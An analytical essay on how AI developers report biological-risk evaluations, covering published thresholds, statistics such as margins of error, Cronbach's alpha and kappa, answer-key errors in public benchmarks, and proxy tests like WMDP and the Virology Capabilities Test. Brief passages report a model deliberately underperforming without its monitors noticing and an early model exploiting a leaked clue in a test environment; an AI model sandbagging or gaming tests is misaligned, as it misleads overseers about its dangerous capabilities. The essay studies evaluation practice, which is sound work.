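AI companies release models so often that findings from spring 2025 may not hold for long, and Reed and colleagues recommended scoring newer reports. The three unmet criteria they single out allow a rough comparison between those findings and what OpenAI and Anthropic published in the second half of 2026. The comparison does not cover Google, which had the lowest scores in 2025.

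The biggest improvement is in falsification conditions. OpenAI defines two levels of biological danger. A model at the "High" level could help a novice with a known pathogen, and one at the "Critical" level could help an expert with a new one. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes indicative thresholds for tests of the Critical level, which OpenAI previously did not publish.

| Test | What the model predicts | Threshold | GPT-6 Astra's best score |
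|---|---|---|---|
| AAV capsid packaging | Which variants of a virus shell will assemble properly | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| SHP2 protein function | How mutations change a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Coronavirus cell entry | How well bat coronaviruses' spike proteins let them enter mammalian cells | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Phage–plasmid co-evolution | Which mutations will appear next in a bacterial virus and in the DNA it interacts with | 9.40 (lower is better) | 12.58 |

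OpenAI also explains where the numbers came from. For three of the four tests, it surveyed 14 outside experts and held several rounds of internal discussion. For the first test, it relied on guidance from internal and external experts. This gives critics much more to examine than a fivefold threshold of unknown origin, and it is hard to see how any of it would help an attacker.

It does not fully meet the criterion. STREAM also covers whether the developer registered its conditions in advance, and readers cannot tell which came first when a threshold is published together with the score. Nor can they tell from the four numbers whether crossing one would be enough for a Critical rating. OpenAI calls the thresholds preliminary and expects to change them. Still, once they are public, readers can hold later models to them or ask why OpenAI changed them. The same four tests appear in OpenAI's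 *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published eight weeks later. That document also lists a multi-select version of virology troubleshooting, whereas OpenAI's 2025 report used an easier format on which o3 showed no improvement over its predecessor.

For its newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI added some tests without thresholds. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of one test, in which the model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory, a task that would take several weeks. OpenAI adds that it does not yet have a threshold for concerning uplift on this test, so readers at least know that the result could not have triggered a higher rating by itself.

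Anthropic's position has changed less. Its report on Claude Mythos 5.1, like the one on Claude Opus 4, has cut-offs for individual tests, but the company still relies on judgement to reach a verdict from the combined results. Mowshowitz asked what higher number would have changed its decision on the next model, a request for the falsification conditions that Reed and colleagues had found missing in 2025.

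OpenAI's 2026 descriptions of its tests don't include the sample question and answer that STREAM calls for, but they give readers much of the same information. For the protein test, OpenAI discloses that the data cover 411 single mutations and that the model sees laboratory results for about half of them and has to predict the rest. Readers can therefore tell whether the model is recalling facts or reasoning, which they can't do for the 33 questions. OpenAI can be this open partly because the tasks are proxies. The protein is an ordinary human one, and the viruses in the co-evolution test infect only bacteria. To that extent, how much OpenAI discloses does depend on how dangerous the material is.

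Elicitation remains harder to judge. OpenAI lists the tools the model had in several tests and gives separate results for a "helpful-only" version, which it trained not to refuse. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) bases its knowledge scores on at least ten runs and distinguishes model variants by which safeguards were on. SecureBio accepted OpenAI's suggestions for eliciting the model's best performance but kept control of the method. Its full report includes a review against AEF-1, a standard for independent assessments that partly overlaps with STREAM.

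These details matter more now because a model might deliberately underperform on tests. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to do this, it could do so without its monitors noticing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, mentions the same worry about the later model's biology results. He doubts, without much confidence, that the later model deserves the Critical rating.

### Omissions that do fit the hazard

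OpenAI's 2026 reports also contain examples of justified secrecy. To test its safeguards, the company developed three detailed scenarios, each with a different pathogen and kind of attacker, and it disclosed that it was withholding them as information hazards. It also invited two leading experts in pandemic science to try to elicit ideas for new biological threats from a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. OpenAI published only the experts' general verdict that the model showed "weakness" at open-ended threat ideation and struggled to combine known concepts in new ways. Turner quotes the company's explanation that publishing specific findings could draw attention to harmful insights.

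In both cases, readers know that something is missing and why, and the reason is a good one. But neither case quite meets STREAM's rule on attestation. OpenAI says it showed the three scenarios to "select trusted third parties", but the passage does not name them or report what they concluded. OpenAI could fix this by adding a paragraph. The two pandemic experts did give a conclusion, but they were carrying out the test themselves, so their verdict is the test's result. An attestation would have to come from someone else who had checked how they reached it.

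Companies can disclose awkward facts when they want to, including the kinds of flaw that outside critics look for. OpenAI reported that early versions of GPT-6 Astra had found a clue in a protein-binding test. The model was supposed to work out how many of five candidates would bind, but the name of a setting in the test environment contained the phrase "single_true". OpenAI gave this as one of its reasons for retiring the test. It retired another test because the "correct" answers were predictions from an older AI program, so a better score might only mean that a model had learned to copy that program's errors.

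### Other explanations

Apart from OpenAI's remarks on hazards, most explanations for the gaps come from researchers who studied the reports, and the companies may have had other reasons. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers withhold sample questions for fear of contamination, but note that publishing one question is much less risky than publishing a whole test. They think developers may sometimes say little about elicitation because their methods have commercial value, since a method that draws out a model's best performance in a safety test may also improve a product. In that case, an independent party could check the method privately.

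They explain the lack of falsification conditions more sympathetically. The science is young, and a company may reasonably prefer to weigh all the evidence together rather than commit to a number that later looks foolish. They therefore ask only for an indicative list of results that would have raised the company's estimate of the risk, and the company could revise that list as it learned more.

McCaslin and colleagues emphasise time pressure. Developers write model reports on commercial schedules, often with contributions from many teams, and people forget things under those conditions. The testing of GPT-6.2 Astra illustrates the pace. SecureBio received access on 26 October 2026, delivered first findings four days later, got updated versions on 6 November and submitted its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, which left the company four days to consider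 that report. The first four days of testing were enough for SecureBio to find that one early version, tested with its external filters off, refused only 2.1 per cent of requests to help evade DNA screening, where earlier models had refused all of them. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every request.

Haste and the lack of a common standard would explain the scattered omissions of 2025 fairly well, since one company left out the intervals and another the expert scores. Self-interest would explain some of them too. Ho and Berg argue that companies have a reason to test or report too little, because a finding of danger brings extra safeguards and delay. Omitting the expert scores did make Google's model look less capable than it was. But OpenAI and Anthropic published expert scores that their models had beaten, and Anthropic applied costly protections because of its results.

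Time pressure before a release is a weaker excuse for omissions that remain afterward, because developers can edit their model reports. A developer that leaves out a maximum score or a margin of error in the rush can add it the following week. OpenAI revised the GPT-6 Astra card on three dates in the month after it came out, correcting some scores on a health test and clarifying the limits of its alignment tests.

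## What can be checked without seeing the questions

If a developer published every harmless number about a test of dangerous capabilities but kept the questions, answer key and rubric secret, outsiders could check part of the developer's validity claim with statistics that psychologists and exam boards have long used on tests of people. The most useful numbers would be the total scores of several models, how often graders agreed, and a table showing only whether each model answered each numbered question correctly.

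Such a table is of little use to an attacker if the developer shuffles the questions and leaves out their topics. Stanford AIMS Lab has published one online for Humanity's Last Exam, a public test of expert knowledge in many subjects. It covers 19 models and 1,792 questions, though 61 per cent of its cells are empty.

The grid below sets out what an outsider could learn about each kind of validity evidence.

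| Evidence | From scores | From an anonymous table | From grader agreement | Only from the items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Nothing | Which questions may be faulty | Nothing | What the test covers and omits |
| Internal structure | Margin of error, given the number of questions | Reliability and item discrimination | Nothing | Why a question gives odd results |
| Agreement with other tests | Correlations, given scores for many models | The same, for parts of the test | Nothing | Whether the tests share questions or shortcuts |
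| Real outcomes | Correlation with trial results, if there are any | Which questions predict those results | Nothing | Whether the tasks resemble real ones |
| Grading | Nothing | Signs of faulty grading | Consistency | Whether the key and rubric are correct |

### Scores and their margins

Anthropic's closed test of bioweapons knowledge had 33 questions. If a model scores 60 per cent on a test of that length, and the questions are like a random sample of all those the experts could have written, the 95 per cent margin of error is

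margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n) = 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 33) ≈ 0.17

where p is the score and n is the number of questions. The model's score on the full range of possible questions could therefore be anywhere from about 43 to 77 per cent. To reduce the margin to five points, the developer would need about 370 questions.

A reader can calculate the margin of error from the score and the number of questions alone, but the true margin may be wider. Experts don't choose questions at random, and if five questions concern the same experiment, a model may get all five right or all five wrong. The test then provides less information than one with the same number of unrelated questions.

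Errors in the answer key are a different problem, because they mostly push a capable model's score down. If a tenth of the key is wrong, a model that knows every answer scores about 90 per cent. More generally,

observed score = (1 − e) × true score + e × m

where e is the share of the key that is wrong and m is the chance that the model's answer happens to match a wrong entry. For a perfect model, m is zero. A model that really knows 80 per cent of the answers would score about 73 per cent on a test with four options per question. If the developer had set its danger threshold at 95 per cent, no model could reach it except by giving wrong answers that matched the key. Readers who saw one model after another level off at 90 per cent might suspect the key, but they couldn't rule out that the last few questions were simply very hard.

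Refusals also lower scores. If a model refuses 40 of 100 questions and answers 45 of the other 60 correctly, its score is 45 per cent with the refusals and 75 per cent without them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which includes a test of knowledge about human pathogens, advises considering accuracy without refusals alongside raw accuracy and the refusal rate, and all three numbers are harmless to publish.

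### The same virology test in two formats

In its 2025 report on o3, OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59 per cent on SecureBio's virology questions. A reader could reasonably have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at solving laboratory problems.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* explains why that conclusion was probably wrong. OpenAI had used a version in which the model chooses a single answer. SecureBio recommends a version, published after OpenAI's report, in which the model has to identify all the correct options. When SecureBio tested both models on that version, o1 scored 35 per cent and o3 scored 44 per cent.

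The second format leaves much less room for guessing. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, each question has four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only for selecting exactly the correct ones. Random guessing would succeed one time in 16 with four statements and one time in 1,024 with ten, compared with one time in five when choosing a single answer from five options. A model can also pick a single answer by recognising one familiar statement or eliminating the implausible ones, while knowing little about the rest.

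Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have reached its ceiling. A ceiling of 59 per cent would be low, and would mean that about two-fifths of the questions were faulty or beyond both models. The comparison is also inexact, because OpenAI had used an early variant of the test with slightly different questions. The nine-point difference could also be noise, depending on the length of the test. The margin of error for the difference between two such scores is about eight points on the 279 questions that the Beam report gives as the full set, and about 13 on the 107 that don't need images.

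Still, outsiders could see that the format mattered without reading the questions, because OpenAI had named its format and SecureBio had published its own method and results. For another test, on laboratory protocols, OpenAI had explained that it changed the format from multiple choice to open-ended answers.

The correction also depended on SecureBio, which had the questions and could run both models again. If OpenAI had written the test itself and kept it private, readers would have known that the format was easy, but not how the models would have scored with a harder format.

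### What an anonymous table adds

Suppose one model answers 20 of 33 questions correctly and its successor answers 24. The scores alone can't show whether the successor is better. With the table of results by question, a reader can count the questions on which the two models differ. If they differ on four and the newer model gets all four right, chance would produce a split at least this uneven one time in eight. If they differ on 14 and the newer model gets nine of those right, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about four times in ten. Neither result is convincing, but the first is better evidence of progress.

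The table also allows a reader to estimate reliability, which is how consistent the results would be if the testers used other questions of the same kind. A common measure is Cronbach's alpha:

α = n / (n − 1) × (1 − V_items / V_total)

Here n is the number of questions, V_total is the variance of the models' total scores, and V_items is the sum of the variances of the individual questions. If a share p of the models answer a question correctly, that question's variance is p × (1 − p). When success on one question is unrelated to success on another, V_items equals V_total and alpha is zero. If the same models do well throughout the test, their total scores vary more and alpha approaches one.

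For example, suppose the question variances on a 33-question test add up to 6.6. If the standard deviation of the models' totals is six questions, V_total is 36 and alpha is about 0.84. If the standard deviation is three questions, V_total is 9 and alpha is about 0.28, so differences between the models' totals are mostly noise. A developer can raise alpha by adding a few very weak models to the table, because they spread out the totals. This doesn't make the test any better at separating two strong models.

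#### Finding suspicious questions

Item discrimination is the degree to which a question separates strong models from weak ones. To measure it, a reader correlates the results on one question with the models' scores on all the others:

r = Cov(X, R) / (s_X × s_R)

X is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, R is the model's score on the remaining questions, s_X and s_R are their standard deviations, and r is the correlation between X and R. If six models score 10, 14, 18, 22, 26 and 30 on the remaining questions, r for question 17 is 0.88 when only the three strongest answer it correctly and −0.88 when only the three weakest do.

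A strongly negative figure is a warning, and a common cause is a wrong answer key. Strong models give the right answer and are marked wrong, while some weak models give the wrong answer that appears in the key. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) lists another cause, a question that depends on some skill besides the intended one, such as coping with an odd format.

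Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, tested how well such warnings work. For nine public benchmarks, they used tables of right and wrong answers to measure how closely each question's results followed those of the other questions. Reviewers, including two medical professionals and a native Thai speaker, then read the 50 most suspicious questions from each benchmark. On the benchmark where the method worked best, they confirmed that 84 per cent of these questions were flawed.

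This result is encouraging for closed tests because the first step can be done without seeing the questions, although the second step can't. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes a different screening method with the same limit. Its flags guide review but don't confirm that a question's content is defective. An outsider with only the table could tell a developer that question 17 looks wrong and ask what an expert found on rereading it. The developer could answer "wrong key, now corrected" without revealing anything hazardous.

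The method also needs many different models. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80, from at least ten organisations, because models with similar training tend to make the same mistakes. A developer that runs a private test only on its own models has far fewer, so the table would be least informative for the tests that outsiders can see least of. A government institute or a firm such as SecureBio, which tests many companies' models, could produce a more informative one.

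In a dangerous capability test, newer and stronger models may refuse a hazardous question that older ones answer. The question will then have negative discrimination even though nothing is wrong with it, so the table should mark refusals separately from wrong answers. A sound question can also look suspicious if the test covers several unrelated skills, because the statistics rest on the assumption that one underlying ability explains the total score.

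#### Comparing the test with other tests

Outsiders who have scores for enough models can check whether a closed test agrees with public tests of the same ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* calls this agreement convergent validity, and calls a weaker correlation with tests of other abilities discriminant validity.

Discriminant validity is harder to show in AI because newer models tend to be better at almost everything. Suppose a closed virology test correlates at 0.90 with other virology tests and at 0.95 with a general science test. The test may mostly measure general ability, and a developer that calls the score "virology troubleshooting skill" would need other evidence for that name.

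### How often graders agree

Two experts who grade the same 100 answers will agree on some of them by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of answers on which they agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose they agree on 85 answers, and each passes 80 of the 100. By chance, both would pass 64 per cent and both would fail 4 per cent, so p_e is 0.68 and kappa is 0.53. If each passed only half the answers, p_e would be 0.5 and the same 85 per cent agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. Readers therefore need to know how many answers each grader passed as well as how often they agreed.

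Kappa can also measure agreement between an autograder and a human expert, and the result would be safe to publish. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI evaluators, recommends checking automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. The group also warns that deciding to automate can lead testers to favour whatever a machine can score easily.

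Checking the grader can matter as much as checking the questions. GSM8K is a public test of primary school arithmetic with answers anyone can verify. Truong and colleagues examined its first 100 questions as graded by one widely used leaderboard. They judged about 30 invalid, and 93 per cent of those had grading faults. For example, the grading program rejected "$7.00" when the key had "7". DeepSeek-R1, a strong model, ranked third from last before revision and second afterwards.

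An autograder that makes this mistake makes it every time, so its repeated grades match perfectly. Comparing its grades with a human's would expose the mistake. But two human experts can also share a mistake, especially if both follow the same faulty rubric, and their kappa would then be high. Agreement figures measure how consistently graders apply a standard, not whether the standard is right.

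### What readers found in open tests

Anyone with the expertise can check a public test directly for faults. The faults they find are a guide to how many errors a closed test might contain.

#### MMLU's virology questions

MMLU is a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects that developers have used for years to compare models. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues had 14 experts check 100 randomly chosen questions from each subject, 5,700 in all. The experts judged whether each question's wording and options were clear, whether exactly one option was correct, and whether the answer key gave that option. They also compared questions with their original sources when they could find them.

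Gema and colleagues estimated that 6.49 per cent of all MMLU questions contain errors. Among the virology questions, 57 per cent had errors, and the answer key was wrong for about three in ten. For one question, the answer marked correct was to send the American army to West Africa to prevent outbreaks of Ebola. Many of the questions with wrong keys were easy, and the researchers suspect that MMLU's makers introduced the errors when copying the questions from a textbook.

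Ten leading models scored between 55 and 60 per cent on all the virology questions, but between 86 and 93 per cent on the valid ones alone. The original scores therefore badly understated how much virology the models knew. In a safety test, underestimating a model's knowledge is more dangerous than overestimating it.

The corrected ranking deserves less attention. One model rose from 16th place to joint first, but only 43 sound questions remained, and three questions separated first place from tenth. The experts also disagreed about some of the faults, with a kappa of 0.67 for virology compared with 0.95 for college chemistry.

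In law and formal logic, some models did at least as well on faulty questions as on sound ones. Correct reasoning should not lead to a wrong answer in the key, so Gema and colleagues take this as possible evidence that the models had memorised the test. Outsiders could look for the same sign of contamination in a closed test only if someone told them which entries in the key were wrong.

#### Chemistry and biology in Humanity's Last Exam

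MMLU took many of its questions from existing sources. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 new questions, written mostly by professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. Its makers offered $500,000 in prizes for good questions. FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. It compared the official answers with published research, using its own search tool and help from some independent experts.

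*About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that peer-reviewed literature contradicted about 30 per cent of the exam's official answers and supported about half, while the remaining 20 per cent depended on interpretation. Scale AI, one of the exam's makers, later checked the answers itself and found an error rate of 18 per cent. Even at that lower rate, a model that answered every question correctly would score well below 90 per cent.

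Part of the explanation is how the makers chose the questions. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the exam's contributors, contributors first tried each question on several leading models, and the makers rejected it if the models answered correctly. More than 70,000 attempts left about 13,000 questions for human review. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy.

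Filtering out the questions that models answer correctly raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose 5 of every 100 submitted questions have a wrong key, and models can answer 76 of the 95 sound ones. The filter removes those 76 but keeps the 5 with wrong keys, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. Of the 24 questions left, 5, or 21 per cent, have a wrong key. A developer that drops easy questions from a closed biology test to keep it challenging applies a similar filter, and outsiders cannot see the result.

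Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and remained uncertain about 689. Some of the revised questions had faults only in the written explanation, which doesn't affect scores. On the questions where they corrected the problem statement or the answer, models' scores rose by 30 to 40 percentage points, and scores on the whole exam rose by 7 to 10. Experts made the final decisions, but AI models helped to find faults and suggest corrections, so some of the gain may come from bringing the answer key closer to the answers models tend to give.

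#### Unpublished answers that proved wrong

A developer might reply that its own questions come from carefully chosen specialists and have never appeared on a public website. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) had both advantages. Its 50 research problems in theoretical physics came from leading experts, who supplied unpublished answers. Each answer was a number or a set of numbers that a model couldn't easily guess, so grading needed little judgement.

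GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to have failed several problems. When the researchers looked more closely and consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. The model's answer matched the corrected solution in every such case, and its final score was 49 out of 50. A separate analysis after the tests found two problems that did not fully specify their conventions, and the researchers widened the answer key to allow for the choices they had seen.

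Chandra and colleagues don't give the number of wrong solutions, so this isn't an error rate. But it shows that a strong model can expose mistakes in a private answer key, and that the testers could easily have counted those mistakes against the model. The testers could settle each dispute by redoing a calculation, but to settle a dispute about why a virus culture died, experts might need to repeat the experiment, which could itself be hazardous.

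A developer could use the same approach on a closed test. It could ask an expert to recheck every question where several strong models give the same answer and the key gives a different one, then publish the number of questions rechecked, the number of key entries changed and the effect on the score. Outsiders would have to trust the developer's account, but if it reported rechecking 30 questions and changing no answers in the key, they would have reason to ask why.

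### Openness does not supply the evidence

Public questions help only if someone examines them, and their makers often skip much of that work. Bean and colleagues found evidence of construct validity for just over half of the benchmarks they reviewed, even though their fairly generous standard counted cases where a benchmark's makers merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better.

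More specific evidence was rarer. Of the papers, 35.2 per cent compared the benchmark with others on a similar subject, 32.4 per cent compared models with people, and 31.2 per cent compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. For 12.3 per cent of benchmarks, the makers took all their questions from whatever data was easily available. Most of the papers defined what they were measuring, but Bean and colleagues considered nearly half of those definitions contested.

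If the developer of a closed test published the number of questions, alpha, a kappa for the grading and correlations with other tests, the test would have more statistical evidence behind it than most academic benchmarks do. An open benchmark still has the advantage that other people can supply evidence its makers left out, as they did for MMLU.

People who can read everything still disagree about how well a benchmark supports its claims. Two reviewers independently read 46 of the papers for Bean and colleagues, and their average kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.52. The version of kappa used assumes that chance agreement is equally likely for every category.

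### Claims that no statistic can settle

Alpha, item discrimination and every margin of error are calculated only from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The anonymous table from a closed virology test would therefore give the same values if it came from a test of crossword clues. The pattern cannot show that the questions concern virology, let alone the part of virology that matters to an attacker.

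The invented bread test could also have excellent statistics. Suppose all 120 questions are about flour. Strong models do well on them and weak models don't, alpha is 0.95, the graders nearly always agree, and the scores closely follow those on other baking tests. If beginners choose flour easily but give up when the loaf burns, the test still doesn't measure what stops them.

Sometimes the gap between what a test measures and what it is said to measure is visible only in the wording of the questions. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score doesn't predict how well it handles larger numbers. A reader couldn't tell this from a table of right and wrong answers, but might notice it within a few questions.

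Only someone who reads the items can also judge whether a question gives away its own answer or whether a fact in the key is out of date. When a test measures the real concern only indirectly, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to support the connection with threat models and expert knowledge. It also advises them to inspect the test items by hand where possible.

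In principle, outsiders could establish a closed test's relevance without seeing its questions by comparing scores with real outcomes. If models with higher scores consistently helped beginners succeed in a laboratory, the test would be useful whatever its questions were. But this would require expensive trials with many models, and responsible researchers would have to use safer tasks than making a weapon. Someone who knew the threat would still have to judge how closely those tasks resembled it.

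## Whether tests made safe to publish still measure the danger

Only someone who reads the questions can judge whether a test covers the steps that matter to an attacker, so some test makers have tried to write questions that are safe to publish. They choose tasks that come before the dangerous work, resemble it or form a harmless part of it. Critics can then check every question, but they also have to judge whether a model's performance on these tasks still indicates anything about its ability to do the dangerous work.

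### What a safer question costs

Suppose the makers of the invented bread test want to know whether a model can rescue a beginner's sourdough. The table starts with the question they would most like to ask and moves towards questions they could safely publish. Each row relies on the assumptions in the rows above it and adds one more.

| Question | What the testers have to assume |
|---|---|
| A beginner's sourdough has hardly risen after six hours in a cold kitchen. What should he do? | A model that answers well could also help in a real kitchen |
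| A beginner's yeast cake has hardly risen. What should he do? | Rescuing a cake takes the same skill as rescuing a loaf |
| This published cake recipe contains one wrong number. Which is it? | Finding a mistake in a text takes the same skill as working out why a cake failed |
| Which gas makes dough rise? | A model that knows the facts can also use them |

All four assumptions may be true, but each needs its own evidence, and a critic who rejects one can reject the conclusion.

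Easy public questions can help rule out danger in a weak model, but they reveal little about a strong one, because a low score on them is more informative than a high one. For example, a model that doesn't know which gas makes dough rise is unlikely to help anyone fix a failed loaf, but a model that does know may still be unable to help.

### WMDP and the science quiz objection

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) is a large public test of knowledge related to weapons. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) objected in *The WMDP Benchmark* that developers' own tests were private and covered only a few routes to harm, which held back other researchers. They released 4,157 multiple-choice questions, with 1,520 on biology, 412 on chemistry and the rest on computer security. The questions cost more than $200,000 to develop.

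Li and colleagues looked for knowledge that was a precursor, a neighbour or a component of the hazard. For example, research on making existing viruses more dangerous is a precursor to designing new ones. They divided biology into three levels: harmless general biology, a middle level that includes expert virology, and instructions for making a weapon, which were too dangerous to print. The biology questions came from the middle level. In chemistry, where one topic can include both mild and very sensitive questions, they wrote questions near the boundary between the two. For computer security, they asked about separate components of a cyberweapon.

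They then filtered the questions, immediately removing any that seemed sensitive to experts. Two more experts checked every biology and chemistry question for sensitive information, and lawyers helped to assess the whole set against US export controls. Li and colleagues also limited their questions about releasing a pandemic pathogen to what historical cases already covered. The test therefore covers less about some of the steps that worried its makers most.

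Ho and Berg object that many WMDP questions resemble science quiz questions. The sample question in the paper does, since it asks which of four mutations a virus often acquires when scientists grow it in cells. A model could have memorised the answer from an article and still be unable to advise anyone. Li and colleagues accept much of this. They took many of the biology questions from open-access papers that were probably in the models' training data, so the test may reward memorised facts. They still defend testing knowledge, partly because some knowledge helps people overcome other obstacles, such as obtaining equipment.

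Ho and Berg suggest that the questions are like this because WMDP was also meant to help researchers make models "unlearn" hazardous knowledge. Li and colleagues' unlearning method cut one model's biology score from 76.3 to 30.9 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Unlearning could be a useful safeguard, but it makes a low score harder to interpret, because a developer that trains its model to do badly on a public test may reduce the score more than the danger. When the researchers applied the method to another model and then trained it further on computer security material, its score on the computer security questions recovered.

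WMDP is most informative when a model does badly, but leading models now score well. In the original paper, GPT-4 scored 81.6 per cent on the biology questions, and by June 2025 Ho and Berg considered the test largely saturated.

### LAB-Bench and planted errors

LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks from FutureHouse, comes closer to laboratory work. For its protocol questions, FutureHouse planted an error in a published protocol (a set of instructions for an experiment), and the model had to find the error. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) describes 125 new questions of this kind, written by experts. An expert changes a detail, such as the temperature at which cells grow, so that the experiment would clearly fail. The question describes the failure and asks what error caused it.

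This method gives each question a definite answer, because the expert knows what he changed, but it also makes the questions artificial. Ho and Berg doubt that planted errors resemble the ones people make, and they point out that an attacker could look up the correct protocol. An attacker who did so wouldn't need a model to correct a temperature from 350 degrees to 220.

A beginner with the correct protocol can still fail, because he may misjudge a step, use a contaminated sample or not recognise what he sees. He needs help with mistakes that aren't in the written protocol. The objection is weaker for someone who has adapted a protocol to different equipment, since he can't look up a correct version.

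Using published protocols also risks contamination, because a model may remember the original and notice the changed number without understanding why it matters. For LABBench2, experts could submit their own protocols, some of them unpublished. This helps at first, but Laurent and colleagues have released the dataset, so later models may train on those protocols too.

LABBench2 also provides evidence that convenient tasks can make a model look more capable than it is. It uses longer protocols than the earlier version, replaces multiple-choice answers with open ones and often requires models to find information for themselves. For the kinds of task that both versions cover, accuracy was 26 to 46 per cent lower on LABBench2, depending on the model. Some of that drop comes from the answer format, and both versions are still computer-based tests. Neither was designed to measure dangerous abilities,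 though OpenAI still listed an open-ended version of the protocol questions among its biological risk tests in October 2026.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

Götting and colleagues at SecureBio introduced the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in 2025 to measure the practical help that quiz questions miss. According to *Biological weapons development*, a TakeOverBench page that tracks models' scores, each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Experts wrote questions whose answers are hard to find by searching, and other experts reviewed them. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that much of the relevant knowledge comes from laboratory meetings and hallway conversations and isn't in textbooks.

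Virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities, partly because of the strict multiple-answer format. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), experts taking static biology tests in this format had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use anything except AI models and colleagues. A virologist with a failed experiment would normally ask a colleague, so the baseline does not represent the best a laboratory could do.

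SecureBio reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61 per cent in autumn 2026, nearly three times the experts' average and about three points above GPT-6 Astra. It scored about the same on VCT-v2, an updated version that is harder to solve with shortcuts. If the model had relied heavily on shortcuts in the original, it would probably have done worse on the update, unless the new questions were easier in other ways.

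These scores come from a version of the model with its external filters off, and they exclude questions the model refused to answer. Excluding them is sensible for measuring knowledge, but a model is likely to refuse the most hazardous questions first, so the scores may reflect the milder part of the test.

Ho and Berg consider VCT much more informative about biological risk than WMDP or LAB-Bench, but it is still a compromise. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes it as covering methods that could be misused while leaving out explicitly hazardous material. SecureBio has other question sets that include practical troubleshooting of agents that could be used as weapons.

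SecureBio restricts who receives the VCT questions, but several companies have them. TakeOverBench quotes Anthropic's statement that major developers share the test through the Frontier Model Forum. Sharing makes scores comparable across companies but increases the risk of contamination.

A high VCT score does not show that a model can get a beginner through an experiment. In 2025 o3 scored about twice the experts' average, but the laboratory trial with models from that year found no significant effect on whether people completed the task. Some sceptics say the main obstacle is hands-on skill, which no written test measures. Ho and Berg think this view may exaggerate its importance, but agree that only physical trials could settle the question.

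According to the summary of *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk by a member of SecureBio's AI team, the team tested AI-written protocols in a real laboratory and confirmed that the abilities shown in written answers carried over to practice. This is better evidence than another written test, though a beginner may still fail with a protocol that works for a trained scientist.

### Harmless organisms and unpublished results

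Testers can also keep the practical work but replace the dangerous organism. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* mentions laboratory studies in which novices attempt "harmless proxy tasks". SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* tests separate steps, such as writing code that makes a laboratory robot mix the right volumes. SecureBio chose the tasks partly because it could score them objectively, and says they cover only part of the route to an attack.

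For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI reported a much longer exercise, Sequitur Research's simulated laboratory test with three harmless organisms. According to the system card, which Turner quotes, the model had to design the experiment, operate instruments, handle samples, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, with no further guidance once a run had started. It also had to plan two rounds of checks on its initial findings.

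Many laboratory skills are the same for harmless and dangerous organisms, so success on this test is relevant to the threat. The test doesn't measure skills specific to the dangerous organism, such as obtaining it or handling it without becoming infected. It also assumed an advanced, well-equipped facility, so it fits OpenAI's Critical level, which concerns help for experts, better than it fits the threat from a novice with improvised equipment.

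OpenAI's Bio-Probe test addresses contamination by using 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet shared publicly. The model receives a description of an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the results support the hypothesis. It cannot have memorised the answer, but it may still score well if it has learned which kinds of hypothesis usually succeed.

The set is also very small. If a model made one yes-or-no prediction per result and got two-thirds right, the margin of error would be about 20 percentage points. Bio-Probe is also less directly related to the threat than its secrecy might suggest, since OpenAI uses it to explore whether a model could help researchers decide which ideas to test. Once the academics publish, OpenAI could release the questions, let critics examine them and collect new results for the next model.

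The table compares these tests. Its assessments of closeness and contamination are judgements.

| Test | What the public can read | Closeness to the threat | Exposure to contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology questions | All the questions | Low; mostly background facts | High; the questions are public and many come from open papers |
| LABBench2 protocol questions | All the questions | Low to moderate; practical, but with planted errors and no focus on misuse | High; the dataset is public |
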